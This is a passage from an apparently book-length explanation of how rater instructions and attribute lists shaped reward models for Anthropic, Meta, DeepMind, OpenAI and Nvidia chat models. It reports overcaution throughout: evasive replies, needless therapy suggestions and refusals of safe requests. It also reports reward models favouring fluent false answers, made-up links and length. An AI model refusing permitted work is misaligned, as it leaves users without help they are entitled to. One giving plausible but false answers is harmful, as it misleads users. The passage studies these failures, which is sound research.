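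A reward model that had learned nothing about harm would pick the better answer in about half of red-teaming pairs. To do much worse, it must have learned to favor a quality that is more common in the worse answers. Suppose, for example, that in most helpfulness pairs, raters choose the answer that does more of what the user asked, so the reward model learns to give such answers high scores. In red-teaming pairs, the user asks for something harmful, so the more compliant answer is usually the worse one. If that is true of 70 pairs in 100, a reward model that scores answers only on compliance will pick the better answer in only 30.

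Conversely, red-teaming data favours answers that withhold help, so a reward model trained only on that data will score such answers higher even when someone asks for a recipe.

This is worse than omission in the formal model, where the robot takes resources from an unlisted attribute but gets no credit for lowering it. A reward model trained only on helpfulness gives higher scores to many harmful answers because they do what the user wants. The language models Anthropic trained for helpfulness alone were also much easier to red-team than those it trained on both kinds of data.

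The instruction about refusing inappropriate requests did not prevent this. Raters in the helpfulness task mostly asked for ordinary help, so they can't have seen many pairs in which one answer refused a dangerous request and the other complied. As with InstructGPT and false premises, the instruction could have little effect because the situation it covered rarely came up.

Reward models trained on a mixture of the two datasets learned to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues suggest that these models may first classify the request and then score the answer accordingly. Larger models were better at judging both qualities. When the researchers weighted harmlessness errors ten times as heavily, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest model and 1.5 percent in their largest. The conflict also seems to be particular to these two qualities, because large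 reward models learned to judge summaries as well without losing accuracy on either.

OpenAI's instructions required raters to weigh a large gain in helpfulness against a small risk of harm. No rater had made that comparison in Anthropic's combined data. Because Anthropic had split the task, the balance depended on the researchers' choices rather than the rater instructions: how much data of each kind they used, how heavily they weighted it, and which prompts they chose for the last stage of training.

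### Models that recommended therapy

Earlier in the project, many of the language models trained on the mixture gave the same exaggerated replies to any question that was even slightly sensitive. For example, if a user expressed any displeasure, the model might recommend therapy or other professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness.

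The reward model's scores supported this. The trained model's answers to red-teaming prompts scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its answers to helpfulness prompts scored well inside that range and could still improve. Such a model would be very hard to provoke into harmful answers but not very helpful.

Harmlessness was easier to learn because the model only has to recognise a harmful request and reply "I can't answer that", which is nearly perfect if the only aim is to avoid harm. Helpfulness requires a different kind of answer for every question, and the answer can nearly always be improved.

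Anthropic's researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator" model, which explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it. Their data could hardly teach this behaviour, because raters always chose the more harmful answer and the conversation continued from there. After the first turn, the reward model's training data contained examples of bad conversations getting worse, but none of a skilful reply that improved one.

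Early versions of the task required raters to provoke the model but choose its less harmful answer. Raters found this confusing and often recorded the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in the final stage of training. They planned to collect new data by having raters choose the best possible response, with clearer instructions about the conflict between the two goals.

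The final models were helpful, and much less harmful than the ones trained for helpfulness alone. But when raters judged only helpfulness, they preferred the models trained without harmlessness data.

### Honesty without fact-checking

Anthropic told raters that "lying isn't helpful" and to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. In the expanded instructions, it asked them to check specific claims and told them in bold type to be very careful not to reward anything false. It also warned them that the model had no internet access and often made up websites, so they should treat any link with great suspicion.

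Raters nevertheless often preferred answers with links that did not work. Bai and colleagues say these are probably among the easiest lies to expose, since anyone can click a link. They add that they had not expected raters to do much fact-checking, even though the expanded instructions asked for it.

Pay may partly explain this. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where raters earn money per task, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this encouraged quick conversations. A rater who stopped to check a claim earned nothing extra. A link makes an answer look well researched, so an unchecked false link could easily count in the answer's favour.

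The reward model had a related weakness in judging honesty. Bai and colleagues tested it on the HHH evaluation, a set of paired answers that Anthropic's researchers had written to represent helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It chose the right answer 86 percent of the time, compared with an average of 75 percent for people in another group's study. But it was confidently wrong about three pairs, all involving honesty. In each, it preferred a fluent, thorough but misleading answer to one that admitted ignorance.

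In the worst example, the reward model scored an answer with false facts and a pretended search, two faults that the rater instructions describe, much higher than a better answer. The user had asked how American presidential elections work. In the higher-scoring answer, the assistant claimed to have searched Google and said that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. There are 538, and a candidate needs 270. In the better answer, the assistant apologised for not knowing and suggested Google.

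Raters' habits may not fully explain the result. People wrote both answers in each pair, and the reward model may have scored them less reliably because it had learned only from answers written by language models. Each pair also contrasted an honest answer with one that seemed more useful. That comparison is hard for a reward model trained on verdicts that combined the two qualities.

However, Anthropic's larger models did better on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, after RLHF than before it. Bai and colleagues presume that the instruction about lying helped, but they did not train a model without it for comparison. Raters can notice some falsehoods without checking anything, and the instruction may have helped to reduce those.

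More obscure errors are harder for raters to catch. When a user asked about the origin of the word "gaol", Anthropic's model traced it to an Old French "gaolie" and a Medieval Latin "gaolium". A professional writer answering the same question gave "gayole" and "gabiola". Most readers would have to look this up to notice the model's mistakes. Bai and colleagues warn that once errors become this subtle, raters will stop penalising them properly. They recommend other methods for teaching honesty, and for any goal where human judgment isn't the best source of information.

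Raters therefore applied honesty, a listed attribute, only as far as they could detect it. If they don't check an answer, the reward model learns to score how honest the answer looks. Later controlled experiments tested how well raters notice factual errors.

### Evasive answers

An evasive answer avoids a sensitive topic without explaining why. Although no instruction listed evasiveness as a virtue, Ganguli and colleagues noticed it in a system that generated 16 answers and showed raters the two that the reward model scored as least harmful. This system was the hardest of theirs to red-team, but it tended to be harmless by being evasive.

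In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic report that the company's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. Once a user had made an objectionable request, it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to raters, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

That description is slightly unfair to the raters. Anthropic had asked them which of two answers was more harmful, and an empty refusal hardly ever is. A rater who found the refusal useless and irritating had no way to record that, so evasive answers could win without any rater liking them. The *Constitutional AI* paper acknowledges in a footnote that the wording of the task may have contributed to this.

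Anthropic changed the instructions for the new paper's comparison tests, telling raters to prefer the more nuanced, open and thoughtful answer over the more evasive one when both were about equally harmless. In the 2022 tests, the model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data had been much more harmless than the one trained on helpfulness data alone. Under the new instructions, the gap was far smaller. The score of the model trained on both also fell late in training, probably because it was becoming increasingly evasive.

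The researchers believe the new wording explains much of the change. The change suggests that one sentence in the instructions can alter which model looks safer, but Anthropic had also retrained the models from a different starting point and switched to raters from the data company Surge AI.

The new instructions applied only to these tests. The human comparisons used for training came from the earlier period, so the reward model trained on them probably still favoured evasive answers. As with InstructGPT, raters judged the finished models by a standard that had not applied to the training data.

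For its new models, Anthropic still collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a language model replaced people in judging harmlessness. The model compared pairs of answers according to one of 16 principles, chosen at random each time. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on both.

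The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, and it explained its objections to harmful requests, as the "hostage negotiator" was supposed to do. When training went on too long, however, it could be too harsh with users, and it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many of its replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage the overreactions and accusations they had noticed, and the answers seemed to improve, although they did not measure this. Revising the principles was quick, whereas changing the old instructions would have meant collecting thousands of new human judgments.

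### Llama 2's two sets of guidelines

Meta also separated the two qualities when it collected data for Llama 2-Chat, a set of models it released in 2023. It gathered 1,418,091 comparisons, several times as many as Anthropic. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *LLAMA 2* that separating helpfulness from safety let them give raters specific guidelines for each. Instructions for making a bomb, for example, could count as helpful but would break the safety guidelines.

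The safety guidelines were more specific than Anthropic's. They listed three categories of risk (criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or money) and ways to attack the model, including false premises, role play and misspelling. Most importantly, they defined a good response as one that deals with any immediate danger first, then explains the risks, and then gives further information if possible. Raters chose the safest answer, not the most harmful one, so the data could include good replies to bad requests.

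Raters in the safety task also marked whether each answer was safe. Only the preferred answer was safe in 18 percent of the pairs, both were safe in 47 percent, and both were unsafe in 35 percent. Meta left out any pair in which the rater had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it assumed that people would prefer the safer answer. Those preferences therefore could not affect the reward model, even if the rater had a good reason for them.

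Meta also used these labels in training, adding a loss term that trained the safety reward model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The share of unsafe answers that the model identified rose from 73 to 90 percent. In Meta's system, unlike OpenAI's, a named attribute could therefore affect the scores directly as well as through raters' preferences.

Because the two goals can conflict, Meta trained two reward models. Each did best on its own kind of data. The safety model correctly predicted 64.5 percent of safety verdicts and 56.2 percent of helpfulness verdicts, while the helpfulness model scored 62.8 percent on safety and 63.2 percent on helpfulness. Both did better than chance on the other quality, whereas Anthropic's models had done worse than chance. These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because Meta trained each model on some data of the other kind.

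Training then used the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke unsafe answers, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. For example, a hypothetical answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 would receive 0.9 if its safety score were 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score were 0.14.

This rule serves the same purpose as the trade-off section in the InstructGPT instructions, but it uses a fixed threshold, while OpenAI's raters had to decide for themselves what counted as only slightly less truthful or harmless. It also depends on how well the reward model detects harm. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55 percent of all the unsafe answers fell below it. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt scored above the 0.15 threshold, the rule used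 only its helpfulness score.

Touvron and colleagues also looked for the kind of overcaution that Anthropic had seen. They kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. Safety improved a great deal and the average helpfulness score stayed the same, perhaps because there was so much helpfulness data. But the model refused more innocent requests as the safety data increased. These refusals remained very rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05 percent, so an average helpfulness score could easily miss them. They were much more common on 210 prompts written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

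Meta built its preference data around helpfulness and safety, with a less definite place for honesty. It described helpfulness as fulfilling requests and providing the information users ask for. This could include accuracy, but accuracy had no reward model of its own. When raters evaluated the finished models, Meta asked them which answer was better, meaning "helpful while also being safe and honest". On factual questions, raters preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT. In some of the examples the researchers examined, both models had answered correctly and raters had chosen Llama 2 for its style, which was not part of the question.

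## Rules for harm: DeepMind's Sparrow and OpenAI's safety labels

Anthropic let its raters decide for themselves what counted as harmful. In 2022, DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, instead broke good behaviour down into short rules for its chatbot Sparrow and had raters judge separately whether it followed each one. OpenAI later wrote a more detailed list, which even covered the tone of a refusal, and had a language model do most of the judging.

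### One rule at a time

Sparrow's raters had two tasks. In one, they talked to the chatbot and chose the best of several possible replies, an overall judgment like those in the earlier projects. In the other, DeepMind gave each rater a single rule and asked them to trick Sparrow into breaking it. The rater then recorded whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

Verdicts on single rules are easier to interpret than overall judgments of harm. When one of Anthropic's red-teamers chose the more harmful of two answers, the record did not show whether they had objected to an insult or to dangerous advice. If a Sparrow rater testing the rule against threats recorded a violation, it could only have been a threat.

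DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow after studying research on the harms of language models and consulting experts. Some banned threats, insults, stereotypes and hateful remarks. Others barred Sparrow from giving medical, legal or financial advice, and from claiming that it was human or had a body.

An answer can be harmful without breaking any of these specific rules, so DeepMind added a general rule against harm. This brought back the broad word that the list was meant to replace, which raters could interpret differently, but they now needed it only for cases the other rules missed. Researchers could also use answers that broke only the general rule to find gaps in the list.

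### Two models in one reward

DeepMind trained a preference model on the raters' choices between replies and a separate rule model on their judgments about whether Sparrow had broken rules. The rule model received the text of a rule along with the conversation and estimated the probability of a violation, so one model could cover the whole list. The earlier reward models never received the raters' instructions.

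During training, Sparrow's reward was the sum of the preference score and the rule model's estimates of how well the answer followed the rules, with small adjustments for length and format. A high preference score could therefore offset a likely rule violation. Meta's rule for Llama 2 was stricter, because an answer below the safety threshold got no credit for being helpful.

After training, Sparrow broke a rule 8 percent of the time when raters tried to trick it into doing so. DeepMind (2022) reported that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. Sparrow presumably broke them less often in ordinary conversation. Raters also preferred Sparrow's answers to those of the models it was compared with, so following the rules did not make it less appealing overall.

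Sparrow could also search Google and show raters the passage that supported a factual claim. Anthropic's raters had often rewarded broken links, and a passage on the screen is much easier to check than a link. Raters judged Sparrow's answers to factual questions both plausible and supported by the evidence 78 percent of the time. This is a weaker standard than accuracy, since a passage can support a false claim. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, an outside commentator warned that search results may be inaccurate or biased.

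### What Sparrow's rules missed

Sparrow still sometimes invented facts and gave off-topic answers. The researchers also found biases that appeared only across many answers. Suppose a chatbot writes a hundred stories about doctors and makes nearly all of the doctors men. A rater who reads any one of the stories has no reason to mark a stereotype. Neither specific rules nor a general rule against harm can catch this bias if raters apply them to one conversation at a time.

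Specific rules can also fail within a single conversation. The commentator in VentureBeat noted that a rule may work in most cases but miss rarer and perhaps more sensitive ones. Geoffrey Irving, a Sparrow researcher, told VentureBeat that the long-term goal was to handle many more rules. He thought they would probably need a hierarchy, with general rules at the top and a lot of detail about particular cases below. OpenAI's safety policies had much the same structure two years later.

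### A hotline for the wrong country

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) opens with a problem OpenAI had when collecting safety data. If instructions leave gaps, raters have to fill them with their own preferences, and the model may become overcautious or adopt an undesirable style, such as judging the user for making the request.

In one of OpenAI's experiments, raters ranked answers to users who had mentioned self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't help someone in another country. The raters were probably trying to be kind, and the number may have looked like the most practical part of the answer to an American. The InstructGPT instructions had told raters to consider readers outside the United States, but only when judging helpfulness.

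Correcting a mistake like this usually means relabelling the data or collecting more. Mu and colleagues wanted a method that would let researchers change a rule without sending thousands of answers back to raters.

They started from two written policies. The content policy sorted requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy gave the right type of response for each category:

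- A hard refusal, for example to a request for malware, is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal, for someone who talks about suicide, declines to give methods but acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help.
- The model should comply with safe requests, including those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

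The researchers assumed that the relevant people had already discussed and agreed on these policies, and did not study how to write them. Their method enforces a list of attributes but doesn't help anyone choose the attributes.

### Small questions for a model

A rater who scores an answer against such policies has to keep many requirements in mind at once. Mu and colleagues observed that language models do worse on that task than on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology. They therefore broke the policies down into 21 propositions, each either true or false of an answer. Examples are that the answer contains judgmental language, that it refers to a policy or law, and that it provides resources such as web links.

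A proposition can count for or against an answer, depending on the type of response. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one. Judgmental language is unacceptable in both. The ideal soft refusal also provides no specific resources, which addresses the hotline problem.

A language model, the grader, reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The method multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds the results to the score from an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on helpfulness comparisons alone:

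total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Each φ is a number from the grader, and each w is its weight. Most φs are the probability that a single proposition is true. Five others are the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content".

The weights were fitted to a ranking of answers based on the policies. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model wrote four answers of known quality. If the request called for a hard refusal, it wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer containing the forbidden content. Fitting adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer scored at least 1 point higher than each worse one.

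In an invented example with only two propositions, a user asks how to make a bomb. Disallowed content has a weight of −3, and judgmental language has a weight of −1.5. The grader gives each proposition a probability of either 0 or 1.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for a bomb | 2.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| Refusal that scolds the user | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
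| Short, polite refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The helpfulness score alone reverses the correct order of the answers. With the rule-based reward, each answer scores 1 point higher than the one ranked just below it, so the fitting stops. If the grader assigned only a 60 percent probability to the second answer being judgmental, the deduction would be 0.9 instead of 1.5.

In an ordinary reward model, raters' choices would determine the weight for judgmental language. Here, the weight is set to produce the researchers' ranking, even if most raters don't mind such language. Raters' preferences still affect the total through the helpfulness score.

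The method needed little human labelling. Researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 answers and used these labels to improve the grader's prompts. Fitting the weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop.

### The comparison with human labels

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. The first learned only from helpfulness data, which contained no unsafe requests. The second also learned from safety data labeled by humans, and the third used the rule-based reward in place of those labels.

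The raters who produced the safety data knew the policies and had been labelling similar prompts for several months. They collected four answers to each prompt and scored each answer from 1 to 7 under detailed guidelines. A perfect refusal scored 7, a wordy refusal scored lower, and any answer with forbidden content scored 1.

To test the finished models, researchers on the team judged answers without knowing which model had written them. They labeled 283 of the prompts as deserving an answer and 70 as deserving a hard refusal.

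| Training | Answers free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it falls sharply if either one is low. Rule-based rewards scored best. The model trained on human safety data was the safest of the three and scored lower only because it refused about 15 percent of safe requests. For example, when one user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in a baseball game, it replied that it couldn't assist.

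The F1 score counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad, which not everyone would agree with. The model without safety training even scores higher than the one trained on human safety data. OpenAI also ran an automatic test on answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test found no unsafe content in 69 percent of answers from the model without safety training, 96 percent from the model trained with rule-based rewards, and nearly 100 percent from the model trained on human safety data. A company worried mostly about dangerous answers might reasonably choose the human safety data.

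After the first training run with human safety data, the model refused every safe request in the test, even though safety data made up only 1 percent of the comparisons. The instructions had told raters to collect varied answers but had not specified how often a safe request should come with a refusal marked as bad, and only a third of the safe requests had one. Across the data, refusals therefore appeared as good answers three times as often as they appeared as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score them almost as highly as helpful replies.

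The researchers repaired the data by adding bad refusals to all the safe requests, and the table shows the model trained on the repaired data. They had also needed weekly audits of the raters' work and further explanations of what "diverse" answers meant. The missing instruction was about which answers to collect, so raters could have followed every rule about quality without preventing the problem.

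In tests of a smaller model, training on human safety data produced the ideal refusal style most often, contrary to what the paper's opening might suggest. An automatic check found that style in 94 percent of cases after this training, compared with 77 percent after rule-based rewards and none after helpfulness data alone. Given detailed guidelines on how a refusal should sound, raters could evidently teach a model not to scold. The judgmental tone came from gaps in the instructions and was not an unavoidable result of using human raters.

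Human labels and rule-based rewards can also be combined. Adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety data raised the share of safe requests that the smaller model did not refuse from 75 to 92 percent. The share of its answers free of unsafe content fell from 99 to 96 percent. These automatic tests used the same propositions as the training reward, which may have favoured the new method, but human judgments of the larger models showed changes in the same direction.

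### What the longer lists cost

DeepMind needed people to annotate more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow, while OpenAI needed only 518 labelled answers. OpenAI's method, however, depended on the grader's accuracy. The largest grader classified propositions correctly 94 percent of the time on average, and the smallest 44 percent. Even the largest was right only 83 percent of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate. A reward built from propositions will be most reliable for qualities that are easy to recognise, such as an apology rather than a correct answer.

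The two lists also differ in how they cover harms that nobody foresaw. Sparrow's raters could use the general rule for these. OpenAI's list has a proposition for unsafe content, but the content policy defines what is unsafe, and the researchers say their example policy covers only a limited number of harms. Harms outside the policy are left to the helpfulness score.

A detailed list also settles questions that reasonable people disagree about. OpenAI's ideal hard refusal contains only an apology and a statement that the model can't help. Anthropic's researchers had wanted an assistant that explained its objections, partly because they disliked evasive answers. Under OpenAI's propositions, an explanation would lower the score as additional content. The rule about resources has a similar drawback, since it withholds an American phone number from an American in a crisis as well as from a user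 in Brazil who couldn't use it.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits behaviour that people can break into clear rules, and that a good essay is much harder to describe this way. They suggest using propositions for simple requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences for qualities such as coherence. Sparrow's designers had similarly kept a preference model alongside the rules.

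### Later work at both laboratories

DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public, and OpenAI has since changed how it trains models to handle unsafe requests. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering. With GPT-5, in August 2025, it moved towards "safe completions", a training approach that rewards the most helpful answer within the safety policy. The model therefore has less need to choose between refusing a request and answering it in full.

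Google's 2025 report on the Gemini 2.5 models also gives guidance on tone. The model should refuse only if it can't find an acceptable way to meet the user's goals, and it should refuse respectfully, without making assumptions about the user's intent.

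## HelpSteer: five rated attributes combined into one reward

OpenAI's rule-based rewards were weighted sums of small judgments a language model made about each answer. Nvidia used the same kind of sum with human ratings. In its HelpSteer datasets, raters scored every answer separately on five named attributes, which makes the datasets the closest public match to the formal model's attribute list.

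Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) objected in *HelpSteer* that a preference comparison does not record why raters preferred an answer. If raters often choose longer answers because they contain more useful information, a reward model may learn to favour length itself. To prevent this, they collected a separate score for each of five attributes.

### Five scales

Every scale runs from 0 to 4, and the rater instructions describe each step in words.

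| Attribute | What raters judge | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Completely misses what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether it is factual and covers everything requested | All wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate and complete, with nothing misleading |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear throughout |
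| Complexity | How advanced its vocabulary and sentences are | Children can understand it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed it is for the prompt | As concise as possible | Particularly long or wordy |

Higher scores are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Complexity and verbosity only describe the answer, so someone other than the rater has to decide whether expert vocabulary or extra detail is good. Verbosity also depends on the prompt. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and explains itself is verbose.

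The second dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kept these scales almost unchanged. Its instructions added a sixth rating, safe or unsafe, and checkboxes for faults such as missing information. Safety never became part of the reward, because Nvidia left unsafe examples out of the data.

The instructions also describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", so raters can use it to reward qualities that the other four attributes don't cover.

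### Raters and agreement

About 200 raters in the United States, hired through Scale AI, scored the 37,120 answers in the first dataset. Each answer had only one rater, so the scores cannot show how often two people would have agreed.

About 1,000 American raters scored HelpSteer2's 21,362 answers, with at least three raters per answer. If the first three gave helpfulness scores more than 2 points apart, two more people rated the answer. Each answer had 3.41 raters on average. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

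| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Clearer instructions probably account for part of the improvement. Raters had not known, for example, whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when rating coherence. But Scale AI also removed raters who often disagreed with others, and only the three closest ratings of each answer stayed in the data. Nvidia then dropped about 10 percent of the samples because their helpfulness scores were still too far apart. Filtering removed about half of the ratings in total, so the final figures partly reflect keeping ratings that agreed.

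Rater agreement on coherence may have been low because the answers hardly differed in coherence. Their average rating was 3.64 out of 4, which left raters little to judge except small faults.

### From five scores to one reward

Nvidia's reward model outputs five numbers instead of one. Training reduces the squared differences between these predictions and the human scores. A weighted sum then turns the five predictions into one reward. For the version built on Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues published these weights:

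reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

For a larger model, Nemotron-4 340B, the weights in the same order were 0.3, 0.74, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33. (The paper prints the first as "0, 3", apparently a misprint.)

The researchers, rather than the raters, chose these weights by searching for the ones that did best on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They then reported their models' results on the same test, 88.8 percent for the smaller model and 92.0 percent for the larger, so the weights had an advantage they would not have on new data.

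The search also gave complexity a positive weight, although raters had no instruction to treat difficult language as better. One point of complexity adds more to the combined reward than one point of coherence.

In an invented example, a user asks how to remove red wine from a cotton shirt. Answer A gives a full method, alternatives and some chemistry. Answer B gives three short steps and leaves out a useful tip about drying.

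| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity | Reward | Reward with verbosity weight at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7.10 | 8.70 |
| Answer B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

Answer B gets the higher reward under the published weights. Answer A gains 0.65 for its extra point of helpfulness but loses 1.2 for its three extra points of verbosity. With the same ratings, A would get the higher reward if the verbosity weight were zero, or any other value above about −0.22.

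When Nvidia trained language models with a weighted sum, it used only the first three terms, with weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45. This formula would also favour answer A. Wang and colleagues say these three weights best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench prompts, but they do not explain why they reported results on the same test with five weights. The verbosity penalty therefore affected the reward model's test results but not the language models trained with a weighted sum.

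HelpSteer had used Nvidia's SteerLM method instead of a weighted sum. SteerLM trains a language model to write answers with whatever attribute scores someone requests. In 2023, the researchers requested 4 for all five attributes, including verbosity. In 2024, they lowered complexity and verbosity to 2 because the answers in the new data were about three times as long and the lower settings gave better results. Across the two papers, Nvidia variously maximised verbosity, set it to a middle value, penalised it and ignored it.

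Other researchers have made the choice of weights more flexible. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) uses the HelpSteer2 attributes to define many targets and tests whether a model can adapt to each. *ORBIT* (2026) raises a model's helpfulness and coherence and lowers its verbosity without further training.

### How many qualities the raters judged

Correctness was by far the best guide to how raters scored helpfulness:

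| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

The correlation of 0.943 between correctness and helpfulness scores means that correctness accounts for about 89 percent of the variation in helpfulness (0.943 squared). Ratings of any one quality vary somewhat from person to person, so this is about the correlation one would expect if raters had judged the same quality twice. The five scores therefore probably measured at most four distinct qualities.

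The first dataset shows a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues report that the other four attributes together explain 73.0 percent of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7 percent, so coherence, complexity and verbosity add almost nothing to the prediction. All four contributions were statistically significant, but with 37,000 answers even a tiny effect can be significant.

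Helpfulness and correctness affect the weighted sum most because they have large weights, vary more than the other attributes and usually rise together. Going by the spread of the human scores in HelpSteer2, a typical difference in the pair changes the reward by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for a typical difference in any one of the other three attributes.

The definitions contributed to the overlap, because correctness included completeness and whether the answer did the task. In one worked example for raters, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One answer only repeats the opening sentence, that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. The answer is true to the passage, but its example scores are 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. Wang and colleagues offer another explanation for the rise in HelpSteer2, which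 is that factual accuracy mattered more to helpfulness once nearly all answers were coherent.

Helpfulness and correctness can still differ even if their ratings are highly correlated in one set of answers. Nvidia retrained its 2023 model several times, leaving out one attribute each time. Leaving out correctness lowered the model's score on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions marked by GPT-4, from 7.54 to 6.92, the largest drop for any attribute. Leaving out helpfulness slightly raised its score on TruthfulQA, from 0.561 to 0.575. This suggests that the two sets of labels taught somewhat different things. But the TruthfulQA score fell further without verbosity (to 0.522) than without correctness (to 0.547), which is hard to explain if each label taught only its own quality.

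### The return to comparisons

Nvidia's later datasets went back to preference comparisons, starting with *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024). The paper released choices that raters had made after scoring two answers on the five scales. Raters marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences.

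The scales were too coarse, which was one reason for the change. Two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness even though one is preferable. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 percent of cases.

Choosing the weights was another difficulty. The researchers tried weights from −1 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on RewardBench itself, but the reward model trained on all five attributes still scored 92.4 percent, compared with 93.0 percent for one trained on helpfulness alone. The difference is small, but a single score is also simpler, since nobody has to decide what to do when attributes conflict.

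Comparisons were not clearly better than ratings. A model trained only on comparisons reached 92.7 percent, and one trained on helpfulness scores first and comparisons second reached 93.7 percent. To get these results, the researchers had to use the strength of each preference, which Anthropic's early reward model had ignored. They multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3:

loss = −m × log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

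A "much better" verdict, with m at 3, therefore counts as much as three "slightly better" verdicts on the same pair.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept this form of judgment in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and collected 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions contributed, with three to five judging each pair. The researchers built a new dataset mainly because people now use models for harder and more varied work, which needs specialist raters. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and software engineering experience to judge code. Agreement after filtering was 0.89. In the 2024 data, similar filtering had raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878. A companion dataset, *HelpSteer3* (2025), contains written feedback and edits.

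Under the HelpSteer3 instructions, raters still score answers on five axes, but they use a separate list of criteria to compare answers. The 2024 instructions, on which HelpSteer3 built, rank instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers are otherwise tied, raters should prefer the shorter one, a preference that researchers had previously built in by choosing a weight.

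According to a language model's analysis of the raters' explanations, 77.5 percent discussed helpfulness, 61.4 percent correctness, and only 5.9 percent stylistic factors such as friendliness or humour. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that their instructions had kept raters focused on substance. However, people do not always know or report what influenced them, and a later test of the HelpSteer3 reward models showed that the rule about ties had not prevented the model trained on English data from favouring longer answers. That model scored the better answer higher 84.6 percent of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8 percent of the time when the worse answer was longer. For the model trained on other languages, the drop was smaller, from 84.7 to 78.3 percent.

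### What the five attributes leave out

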